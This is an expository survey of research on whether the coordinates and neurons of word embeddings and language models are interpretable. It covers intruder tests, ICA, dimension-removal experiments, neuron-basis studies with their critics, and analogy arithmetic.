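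Each question showed six words to three judges, and the majority answer counted. With 50 coordinates, the judges found the intruder for 44% of the SVD coordinates and 72% of the sparse ones. With 300, the figures were 46% and 92%. With 1,000, of which Murphy and colleagues sampled 300, they were 28% and 86%.

Some of the questions were too easy. In one published example, "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", a judge can find the answer by noticing the adverb, without thinking of the parts of a house.

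Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied a similar method to four existing kinds of embedding, including GloVe and skip-gram. The new vectors had at least ten times as many coordinates, and more than 90% of their values were zero. Three judges answered 100 questions about the original vectors and 100 about the sparse ones, covering 25 coordinates from each kind of embedding. Each question mixed a coordinate's four top words with an intruder, which the judges had to find. They averaged 57% correct on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones. In one question, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity", but it takes some effort to name what the other four words have in common.

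In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a small early sparse autoencoder to turn each 300-number vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, mostly at or near zero. They too used five words and the majority vote of three judges. The table shows the main scores from all three experiments.

| Experiment | Questions per condition | Chance | Original vectors | Sparse vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
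| Murphy and colleagues, SVD, 300 coordinates | 300 | 17% | 46% | 92% |
| Faruqui and colleagues, four kinds of embedding | 100 | 20% | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 300 | 20% | 23% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 300 | 20% | 26% | 75% |

Sparse vectors scored higher than the original vectors in every comparison, but the original vectors' scores range from 23%, barely above chance, to 57%. The choice of coordinates probably explains much of this range. Faruqui and colleagues tested the coordinates whose values varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues tested all 300. Subramanian and colleagues also used their own test on the sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues, with a random sample of coordinates, and got 28% and 42% instead of 71%. The vectors were shorter this time, with 1,000 numbers instead of up to 3,000, which may also have mattered. The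 popular claim is about coordinates in general, so the results on all the coordinates are the better guide to it.

With 300 questions, pure guessing scores 20% on average, with a standard error of 2.3 points. GloVe's 23% is hard to distinguish from guessing, and word2vec's 26% is a little above it. This is close to what we would expect from the rotation argument. Even the small excess may not mean that the axes are special, because words with similar meanings lie close together, so the top words along a completely random direction might also have something in common. None of these experiments included the right control, which is a random rotation of the same vectors.

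However, the judges agreed too often to have been just picking at random. All three chose the same word on 22% of the GloVe questions, compared with the 4% expected if each had guessed independently among the five words. If they had usually agreed on the intruder, the score would have been well above 23%, so they must often have agreed on one of the coordinate's own top words, as with "taxis".

The table doesn't show that Subramanian and colleagues chose their network's settings with an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgements, so they were partly optimising for the test. With 2,000 or more coordinates, the words on each one became even more coherent, but performance on other tasks dropped severely. They point out that giving every word its own coordinate would be perfectly readable but much less useful. At 1,000 coordinates, the effects on other tasks were mixed. For vectors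 made from GloVe, accuracy at sorting questions by type rose from 82.8% to 88.2%, while the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.65. For word2vec, that correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

Embeddings are also harder to read when each word uses many coordinates. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, take from psychology the estimate that a person can list or keep in mind roughly ten features. They kept only the largest entries of each vector, set the rest to zero, and checked whether similarities still matched human ratings, but they ran no intruder test of their own. The match held up down to about 50 entries per word, for both ordinary word2vec vectors and sparse ones. At ten entries it got worse, most of all for word2vec.

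The word "mint" has good coordinates in SINr, a method that builds coordinates from groups of words that occur together. The top words of its three strongest coordinates are "tbsp, oregano, diced, dijon" for the herb, "Gibson, gigged, charvel, Ibanez" for guitars in mint condition, and "minted, minting, hoards, coinages" for the making of coins. In word2vec, the top words of its strongest coordinate are "scalar, tablespoon, vesicular, dystrophy", and the same coordinate is also the strongest for "insulin" and "oxygen".

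### Choosing the axes after training

Sparse methods replace the embedding with one that has more coordinates. Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the original number of coordinates and all the information, and changes only the axes. Training leaves word2vec's axes more or less arbitrary, so there is no reason not to pick better ones afterwards.

Engineers first used ICA to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking in one room. It begins by centring the vectors and "whitening" them, which means stretching the space until every direction has a variance of 1. PCA has nothing left to find at this point, because it looks only at variance. ICA then computes

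S = ZR

where Z holds the whitened vectors and R is the rotation that makes the values on each axis look as little as possible like a bell curve.

The axes are chosen to avoid bell curves because mixtures of features tend towards them. Suppose two unrelated features are each 0 for nine words in ten and either +3.16 or −3.16 for the rest. Each has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 10. On an axis halfway between them, where a word's value is (x + y)/√2, the variance is still 1 but the kurtosis falls to 6.5, closer to the bell curve's 3. Turning the axes to maximise kurtosis recovers the two original features.

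In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and labelled each new axis with the word that had the highest value on it. The axis [dishes] also had high values for "meat" and "noodles". "Ferrari" was high on [cars] and [italian], and "Kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese], so each word's vector was roughly the sum of its components along a few labelled axes.

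The researchers chose these labels themselves, which the intruder test is meant to avoid. Their comparison of languages is better evidence. They took vectors for seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, each trained on its own text, and applied ICA to each language separately. Then they used translations to look for matching axes. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals appeared in every language. ICA axes from BERT and several image models also lined up with those of the word vectors. Picking the best match for each axis would produce some agreement by chance, but PCA axes matched less well under the same procedure. So the ICA axes seem to reflect something in the data, not just the labeler's interpretation.

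Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, used the intruder test to evaluate ICA. They trained 512-coordinate word2vec vectors on a corpus of mostly news and asked about the highest and lowest values of every coordinate, which made 1,024 questions. Three judges saw five words per question. On average, they found the intruder in 31% of the questions for the original coordinates and 42% for the ICA ones.

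The 11-point improvement understates the difference, because most ICA coordinates were one-sided, with a distinct group of words at one end only, so about half of the questions had no good answer. If judges always found the intruder at a readable end and guessed everywhere else, ICA's score of 42% would mean that 54% of its coordinates have a readable end, against 27% of the original ones. All three judges agreed on the true intruder 190 times for ICA and 90 times for word2vec. For word2vec, they agreed on a wrong word more often, 120 times.

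Some of the new coordinates were very specific. One corresponded to the surnames of famous people called David, and others to years, percentages and basketball scores, as might be expected from a corpus of news. Other coordinates could be usefully combined. In vectors trained on fiction, Musil and Mareček multiplied each word's values on a "sound" coordinate and an "animals" coordinate, and the words with the highest products were "growl", "barking" and "purr".

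### Language models as judges

Human judges cost money, and *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that their work yields only a yes or no for each coordinate, not a degree. In their 2024 work on ICA, Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced judges with a score that compares the average distance between an axis's top five words with the distance from those words to random intruders. This saves money, but the distances also come from embeddings, so the score can't detect when an embedding puts together two words that people would keep apart.

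A language model can also answer the question. Musil and Mareček found that GPT-3.5 favoured words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times, moved the words around, and required at least three correct answers. GPT-3.5 passed 467 of the 1,024 questions for ICA, 292 for the original coordinates and 274 for principal components, so the directions of greatest variance are apparently no easier to name than the original coordinates. GPT-4, which they tested less extensively, passed 524 for ICA and 273 for word2vec. The methods ranked in the same order as they did with people. The models' percentages aren't comparable with the human ones, because guessing at random each time would pass the three-out-of-five rule on only 6% of the questions.

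Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, used a much more recent judge, Claude Opus 4.7, on an embedding that they had trained to be readable. Sparsity limits how many words have high values on a coordinate. Their method limits which words do, by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each coordinate, part of this penalty is

Σ vᵢ |rᵢ − r̄|²

where rᵢ is the vector of word i, the weight vᵢ grows with the square of the word's value on the coordinate, and r̄ is the weighted average of the vectors. If "mother" and "father" are both high on a coordinate, the penalty is small, because their vectors are close together. A coordinate that combined "mother" with "March" would cost more. A further part requires every word to have some coordinate that describes it well.

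Gaukstad and colleagues studied a tiny version of BERT with two layers, 256 coordinates and a vocabulary of 2,000 words. They gave Claude the top ten words for each coordinate and asked whether all ten belonged to one category. Claude accepted 81 of the 256 coordinates in the first training run and an average of 88 over five runs. The training penalty hardly affected the model's accuracy at filling in missing words, which was 52.4%, compared with 52.9% for an ordinary version.

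For comparison, Claude also judged a version without the penalty and accepted none of its coordinates. This version still allowed only non-negative numbers, and Claude never judged the ordinary embedding, which also has negative ones. The result shows that in this model, non-negative numbers alone were not enough for Claude to accept a coordinate, and that Claude doesn't approve every list it sees.

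The count of zero depends on a strict standard. One of the rejected lists was "scotland, moving, australia, wales, cardiff, ireland, virginia, located, india, pennsylvania", in which all but two of the words are places. Gaukstad and colleagues say that a looser standard would have accepted nearly all the coordinates of their own embedding, and that the exact counts should be taken with "a grain of salt". They also counted the coordinates whose top 20 words overlapped by more than half with the neighbourhood of some word in the ordinary embedding. The average was 77 with the penalty and one without it, which is further evidence of a gap between the two versions.

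Their full list of the 81 coordinates raises a different doubt, which is whether the labels are specific enough. Eight of the coordinates are years, so the label "years" is correct for each of them but doesn't distinguish one from another. Another eleven are numbers, and 32 are groups of verbs, five of which have the same label, "Past action verbs". One of the five begins "lost, achieved, filmed, dropped, held". An intruder test would be harder and more informative if the intruders came from neighbouring coordinates.

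### Beyond the top words

All of these tests examine the extremes of a coordinate. Subramanian and colleagues used a vocabulary of 17,000 words, so the four words in a question were about 0.02% of it. A correct answer is good evidence that those four words belong together, but it doesn't show whether the label fits the thousands of words ranked below them.

A coordinate's name may not fit even its top-scoring examples when the text comes from a different dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at individual units, which they call neurons, in BERT's final layer. Many appeared to encode one simple concept, but the patterns weren't consistent across datasets. They attribute this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to common datasets containing only narrow slices of all possible English sentences.

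A narrow dataset can produce a misleading label for a unit. Suppose a unit's value is the sum of two features, sport and dates. In a collection of match reports without dates, the sentences with the highest values will all be about sport, so anyone would label the unit "sport". In a collection of contracts, the top sentences will all contain dates, so the label would be "dates". Each label is accurate for its own collection but leaves out the unit's other feature.

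Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels for neurons that promote one particular next token may escape the illusion, because each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the datasets in The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose. It leaves the behaviour of neurons below their top range to future work.

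Most values fall in that range. On the ICA coordinates of Musil and Mareček, most words are near zero and a small group is far from zero at one end. A high value on the "sound" coordinate is informative, but a strongly negative one doesn't mean silence. A middling value might mean that a word has a little to do with sound, or it might be crosstalk from other features, and the intruder test can't distinguish the two. Subramanian and colleagues avoided much of this problem by adding a training penalty of z(1 − z) for every entry z. The penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so few middling values remain.

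A good name also doesn't show that a model uses the coordinate in the way the name suggests. Musil and Mareček expected ICA to leave performance unchanged, because it re-expresses the same vectors without adding information, yet it raised the naming score from 31% to 42%. Chang and colleagues had already found that the type of topic model that usually predicted unseen documents best also had the topics that judges found hardest to understand.

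## Removing coordinates and switching off neurons

One can test what a coordinate does by deleting it and seeing what gets worse, instead of trying to name it. If a single coordinate held everything an embedding recorded about sport, deleting it would spoil searches about sport and leave other searches unaffected. Researchers have deleted hundreds of coordinates at a time, mostly because shorter embeddings take up less storage, and performance on most tasks drops very little.

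### Half the coordinates are usually enough

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six text embedding models on 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. They removed a random share of the coordinates, reran the tasks, and repeated this with ten different random choices. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept after losing half its coordinates.

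| Model | Coordinates | Search | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9% | 97.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the drop as less than 10%, which is true of every figure here except Contriever's search score. Scores varied little between the ten random choices of which half to remove, and removing coordinates from the end of the list had much the same effect. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its performance even without the last 90% of its coordinates.

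Cosine similarity adds up many small contributions, and half of them give a good estimate of the total, much as a poll of some voters does for an electorate. Suppose the axes point in random directions relative to whatever the embedding stores. A cosine of s, recomputed from k of the d coordinates, will then typically be off by about

(1 − s²) √(1/k − 1/d)

For a cosine of 0.7, the error is 0.016 when 512 of 1,024 coordinates are kept and 0.18 when only eight are kept. An error of 0.016 would rarely cause a good review to be classified as bad, but a search engine has to rank the right document above close competitors, whose cosines may differ by only 0.01.

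*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports similar results for models that take an instruction or a short prefix along with the text. Keeping only the first quarter of the coordinates lowered scores very little, and choosing coordinates at random or using PCA led to similar trends. For gte-Qwen2, eight of its 3,584 coordinates were nearly enough for classification. With two, it scored 76.34, more than E5-large's 75.69 with all 1,024 coordinates. Search scores fell sooner, though gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points when reduced to 512 coordinates.

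Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, also stored each remaining coordinate less precisely. At 0.01% of the original storage, or about 11 bits per text for gte-Qwen2, the model kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its search score. Search needed 1% of the storage to recover 96% of its score. The classification result reflects the tasks as much as the embeddings, because most of the tasks ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is toxic, which one bit is enough to answer.

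The same cut can do severe damage inside a generative model. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final vector from which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict the next token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen kept 99% of its score and Llama 85%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama fell from 76.4% correct to about 1%, and Qwen from 76.6% to between 1% and 5%, probably because arithmetic answers take many tokens. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting a hundred right in a row. On the reading test SQuAD, both models scored exactly 50.07 whichever half was missing. The paper counts this as a success because the scores barely changed, but the identical results look more like a minimum that any model can reach than preserved ability.

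### Are the embeddings redundant?

Tsukagoshi and Sasano attribute the robustness to redundancy. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the texts differ from one another. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 11 with instructions for clustering, 22 for classification, and 32 to 38 for search and sentence similarity. Performance held up best after coordinates were removed on the tasks with the lowest intrinsic dimensions.

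Takeshita and colleagues reject this kind of explanation. They trained BERT and another model, T5, to produce text embeddings, and saved copies at several stages of training. The coordinates became less correlated with one another as training went on, so deleting half of them should have done increasing harm. The harm didn't increase, but half-length embeddings kept roughly 98% to 102% of the full-length score at every stage, which leaves little variation for any cause to explain.

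Weakly correlated coordinates can also be highly redundant. If 1,000 coordinates are random mixtures of the same 32 independent quantities, the correlation between two of them is typically about 1/√32, or 0.18, yet 32 of the coordinates would generally be enough to reconstruct the other 968.

Takeshita and colleagues prefer another explanation, that many coordinates lower performance. When they removed one coordinate at a time, the average score rose for 430 of E5-large's 1,024 coordinates on classification and for 595 of MPNet's 768 on search. Removing coordinates at random would then lower scores only slightly, because it takes out harmful coordinates along with useful ones. Removing only the harmful ones raised Sentence-T5's search score above the original, while removing only the useful ones made scores fall quickly.

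Removing a single coordinate has a tiny effect, though. All of E5-large's classification scores lay between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. Even removing a coordinate with no particular role would swap a few nearly tied documents or labels, raising the score about as often as lowering it. MPNet has 595 harmful coordinates on search but only 246 on classification, so most of those that harm search don't harm classification. The paper reports, as evidence of a common pattern, that more than 20% of MPNet's coordinates were harmful in five of the 13 search datasets. But if every coordinate had an independent 40% chance of being harmful in each dataset, 22% would be harmful in exactly five. The harm may therefore be largely due to chance in particular datasets.

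### Spread out, or stored in copies?

One can remove half of the coordinates at random from the six models' embeddings without doing much damage. This suggests that the models don't store each important feature in one coordinate and nowhere else, though single coordinates may still mean something. An embedding that did store features this way would be as fragile as the count vectors for "cherry" and "digital", which have three labeled coordinates and a cosine of 0.018. Without the "pie" coordinate, "cherry" has only its counts of 8 and 2 for "data" and "computer", and its cosine with "digital" rises to 0.86.

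However, the information in meaningful coordinates would survive if those coordinates had backups. If r coordinates all recorded whether a text was about sport, removing a random half of the embedding's coordinates would remove all r of them with a probability of about 1/2ʳ, which is 25% for two copies and 3% for five. Levy and Goldberg's explicit vectors probably contain many partial copies of this kind, since many of their labeled coordinates stand for words that appear in similar contexts. We therefore can't use robustness to random removal to tell such an embedding from one that spreads every feature across all its coordinates.

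Kisako and colleagues' compression method is a useful comparison because it scrambles the axes. It finds the main components of the embeddings and then rotates them randomly, which would mix up any labels they had. The 99.5% classification score came from embeddings processed this way. Arbitrary axes would therefore produce robustness, but that doesn't prove the original axes are arbitrary.

The intruder tests are better evidence against labeled copies. If five coordinates of a GloVe vector each recorded sport, their top words would be about sport and judges would easily have found the intruders, but across all of GloVe's coordinates the judges did little better than guessing. Those tests used word vectors from the 2010s. For current text embedding models, a more informative experiment would check whether deleting one coordinate hurts performance on texts about one subject more than on others,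 and whether this pattern disappears after a random rotation. A score averaged over whole datasets would hide such differences.

### A few very large coordinates

The outlier coordinates found inside transformers also appear in finished text embeddings. Takeshita and colleagues averaged the embeddings of many search queries and looked for coordinates more than three standard deviations from the rest. E5-large had one, E5-Mistral had 32, and the other four models each had two to five.

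Such a coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without affecting a search. Take two embeddings that both have the value a in the outlier coordinate, while their other coordinates form vectors of length 1 with a cosine of s. The cosine of the full embeddings is

(a² + s) / (a² + 1)

If a is 3, a pair of texts with s = 0.2 gets a cosine of 0.92, and a pair with s = 0.8 gets 0.98. Nearly all texts look alike, but the order is still correct because the cosine rises with s. A cosine of 0.9 therefore doesn't prove that two texts mean the same thing, though cosine can still be used to find the closest document.

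An outlier coordinate does more harm when its value varies from text to text. Suppose the value is 3 for the query, 3 for an unrelated document with s = 0.2, and 1 for a relevant document with s = 0.8. The relevant document then has a cosine of 0.85 and ranks below the unrelated one, which has a cosine of 0.92.

In five of the six models, removing the outliers changed the search score no more than removing the same number of ordinary coordinates did, as one would expect if the outliers' values were nearly constant. The exception was E5-Mistral, which scored 0.651 on search without its 32 outliers (0.8% of its coordinates) and an average of 0.626 without the same number of other coordinates. Of its 19 most harmful coordinates, 12 were outliers. Deleting outliers inside a network is riskier. Takeshita and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing a few of them from a language model's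 weights massively reduced its performance.

### Training the first coordinates to stand alone

Ordinary training treats all positions in the list alike. Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, gives them an order. The loss is calculated several times for each example, from the first 64 coordinates, the first 128 and so on, and training minimises a weighted sum:

c₁ L(x₁ … x₆₄) + c₂ L(x₁ … x₁₂₈) + … + c₅ L(x₁ … x₇₆₈)

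The first 64 numbers appear in every term, so they have to work as a small embedding on their own. Users can then store whichever length they have room for. Many recent text embedding models, such as Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma, have this feature.

It is less clear whether embeddings need Matryoshka training to work well when shortened. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) compared eight existing models, then trained five pairs that differed only in whether they had Matryoshka training. They tested the models on 24 tasks, cutting coordinates from the end of each embedding. In the matched pairs, the ordinary embeddings were almost always better until about 80% of the coordinates had been removed. Matryoshka training helped only beyond that point. The paired models were small and trained fairly simply, but the larger existing models showed no clear advantage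 for Matryoshka training either.

The first coordinates of the Matryoshka models varied much more from text to text than those of ordinary models, so they evidently carry more of the information. But this doesn't mean that each coordinate has an identifiable meaning. If we rotate the first 64 coordinates among themselves, the dot products at all five lengths stay the same. The same is true if we separately rotate coordinates 65 to 128, or any later block. Matryoshka training therefore distinguishes a few blocks of coordinates, but leaves the axes inside each block as arbitrary as they are in ordinary models.

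### Neurons are a different kind of unit

In 2026 several groups reported that large parts of language models are readable after all. Their results concern neurons, which differ from the coordinates of an embedding in a way that matters here. Each neuron's value h, the output of its nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector w that belongs to that neuron alone. A feed-forward layer with n neurons adds all of these products to the stream:

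new stream = old stream + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with coordinates directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". Then they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that could maintain this preference while every other unit of the same kind was fixed at its average value. A circuit's score is

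faithfulness = (p(circuit) − p(none)) / (p(full model) − p(none))

where p is the strength of the preference and "none" means that all the units are at their averages. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 units, the averaged one by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9.

The units were either the neurons' values h or the coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the stream. That vector is a weighted sum of the neurons' fixed vectors, so the neurons' values fully determine it. But circuits made of coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. With a better method for choosing the units, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, matching the best results from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because they have a privileged basis, unlike the layer's output.

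To test whether a small circuit is also readable, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, requires first identifying the state as Texas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, the experiment shows that readable neurons exist and can have the expected effects, but not how common they are.

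### How many neurons have one job?

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". It estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and had earlier started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

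The share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata argues that the later uses are branches of the original one, and that most of what earlier researchers took for unrelated meanings developed this way. The share also depends on how weak a response one examines. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the figures preliminary and advises against relying on the exact percentages.

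The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks (the experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. For every token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of what an expert neuron contributes comes from its extreme values, which are also the ones shown in a list of top examples. For the word vectors used in the intruder tests, there was no similar evidence that a coordinate's highest values were the ones that mattered.

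They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. In one test, a language model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy contrast. A passage about Colorado, for example, differs from random text in many ways, so a rough description would often be enough. Comparing passages about Colorado with passages about Utah would be a stricter test.

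In a more demanding test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. The language model then guessed the neuron's value at each token from the description alone, and the researchers replaced the real values with these guesses. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The result applies where the neuron fires strongly, and the descriptions were less precise for weak firing.

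Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focus on what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings, and its automatic description, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

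This 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron that added "John" in one context and "Paris" in another would have two functions, even though it would never contribute both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them for concepts related to the fact. Knowing what one neuron does is therefore not enough to explain how the model reached an answer.

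### Replies from the critics

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the October essay little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The November papers have since supplied measurements for part of it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His objection still has force, because a dictionary of a million neurons wouldn't by itself explain how they work together.

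A pseudonymous reply took up the claim of sparsity, the idea that only a few neurons matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the figure of 92.2% came from a single model and tested 23 others with up to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, or dense, models:

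| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Nobody can read 286,000 values for every token, even if each value is clear. These counts don't conflict with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because choosing between "are" and "is" is one narrow task, while the loss covers everything the model predicts.

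The reply also questions the sparsity of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire studied. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that remains from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together instead lowers that share to 12% within the same loss limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router sends similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router depends less on what the token is. The study measures only how many neurons a model needs, and a test of whether their labels are right is still to come.

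In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), expects at least some of Goodfire's findings to carry over to other models, but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. The critic also recalls that a main reason for studying networks this way was to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. Labels derived from ordinary text may fail in those situations, as BERT's did when the dataset changed.

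### From neurons back to coordinates

Even if every neuron has one clear function, the coordinates of the residual stream could still be unreadable. Rotating the stream by a matrix Q, as Ashkboos and colleagues do, can change every coordinate without changing any neuron's value. A neuron's fixed vector w becomes wQ, but its label remains as accurate as before. We therefore can't determine from the neurons whether the coordinates have meanings.

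In a two-coordinate example, a "Texas" neuron writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a "capital" neuron writes along (0.8, −0.6). When both have the value 1, the stream contains (1.4, 0.2). Neither number measures Texas or capitals, because each adds contributions from both neurons. The dot product with (0.6, 0.8) recovers the Texas neuron's value of 1. If a third, "rivers" neuron adds (0, 0.5), the same dot product gives 1.4, because the rivers direction overlaps with the Texas direction.

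Real streams are far more crowded. One neuron in Arora and colleagues' circuit is number 14,335 in its layer, so that layer alone has over three times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and dozens of layers write to the same stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model probably packs extra features into the stream along overlapping directions, but not into its neurons. Her reasons are that compression is much more necessary in the stream and that overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If so, neurons could be easy to read even in a model whose stream coordinates are unreadable.

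A text embedding also doesn't include the values of the neurons that wrote to the stream. It contains only the averaged stream, or something computed from it. Labeled neurons could still help, because each has a fixed vector w that could serve as a named direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such vectors to steer open models and found that they worked about as well as specially trained directions.

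## Relations between words: analogy tests and agreement between models

A neuron's fixed vector is one kind of direction that may deserve a name. An older way to find such a direction is to subtract one word's vector from another's. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues proposed that the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so that a single arrow represents the relation wherever it occurs. Adding that arrow to "king" should then lead to "queen":

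king − man + woman ≈ queen

The sum hardly ever lands exactly on a word, so the method takes the nearest one. For the question "a is to a* as b is to what?", the answer is the word x that maximises

cos(x, b − a + a*)

Suppose the vector for "man" is (2, 0, 0), the vector for "woman" is (2, 0, 1) and the vector for "king" is (2, 3, 0). The sum for "man is to woman as king is to what?" is then king − man + woman = (2, 3, 0) − (2, 0, 0) + (2, 0, 1) = (2, 3, 1).

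| Word | Vector | Cosine with (2, 3, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| king | (2, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| queen | (2, 2, 2) | 0.93 |
| throne | (0, 3, 0) | 0.80 |
| woman | (2, 0, 1) | 0.60 |
| man | (2, 0, 0) | 0.53 |

The nearest word is "king", which was in the question. "Queen" is the answer only because the standard procedure excludes a, a* and b.

### Scores with and without the question words

Mikolov and colleagues built a test from this idea, the Google analogy set, which has 19,544 questions about 14 relations. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg ran the method on their word2vec vectors and got 62.7% of the answers right, choosing each answer from about 190,000 words. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot got 74% with the widely used Google News vectors, but accuracy fell to 21% when they allowed the question words as answers.

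Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that analogy arithmetic usually returns the word it started from if the input words are allowed as answers. In b − a + a* (for example, "king" − "man" + "woman"), the word nearest the result was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

A little algebra shows how far apart the arrows must be for this to happen. Let θ be the angle between the arrow from a to a* and the arrow from b to the correct answer b*. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

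|a* − a| cos θ > |b* − b| / 2

If the two arrows are equally long, they have to lie within 60 degrees of each other. Most pairs in Linzen's test evidently failed this condition. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also concludes, from its own measurements, that the arrows are not similar enough for the arithmetic the test requires. So the arrow is not the same for every pair, but the arrows could well share a general direction. Arrows 70 degrees apart, for example, have a cosine of 0.34, far above the 0.04 or so typical of unrelated directions in 600 coordinates.

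Linzen objects that the exclusion is a rule built into the solver, so it can't count as evidence about the geometry of the space. He grants that it can be defended, since a person who understood the question wouldn't answer "king" either.

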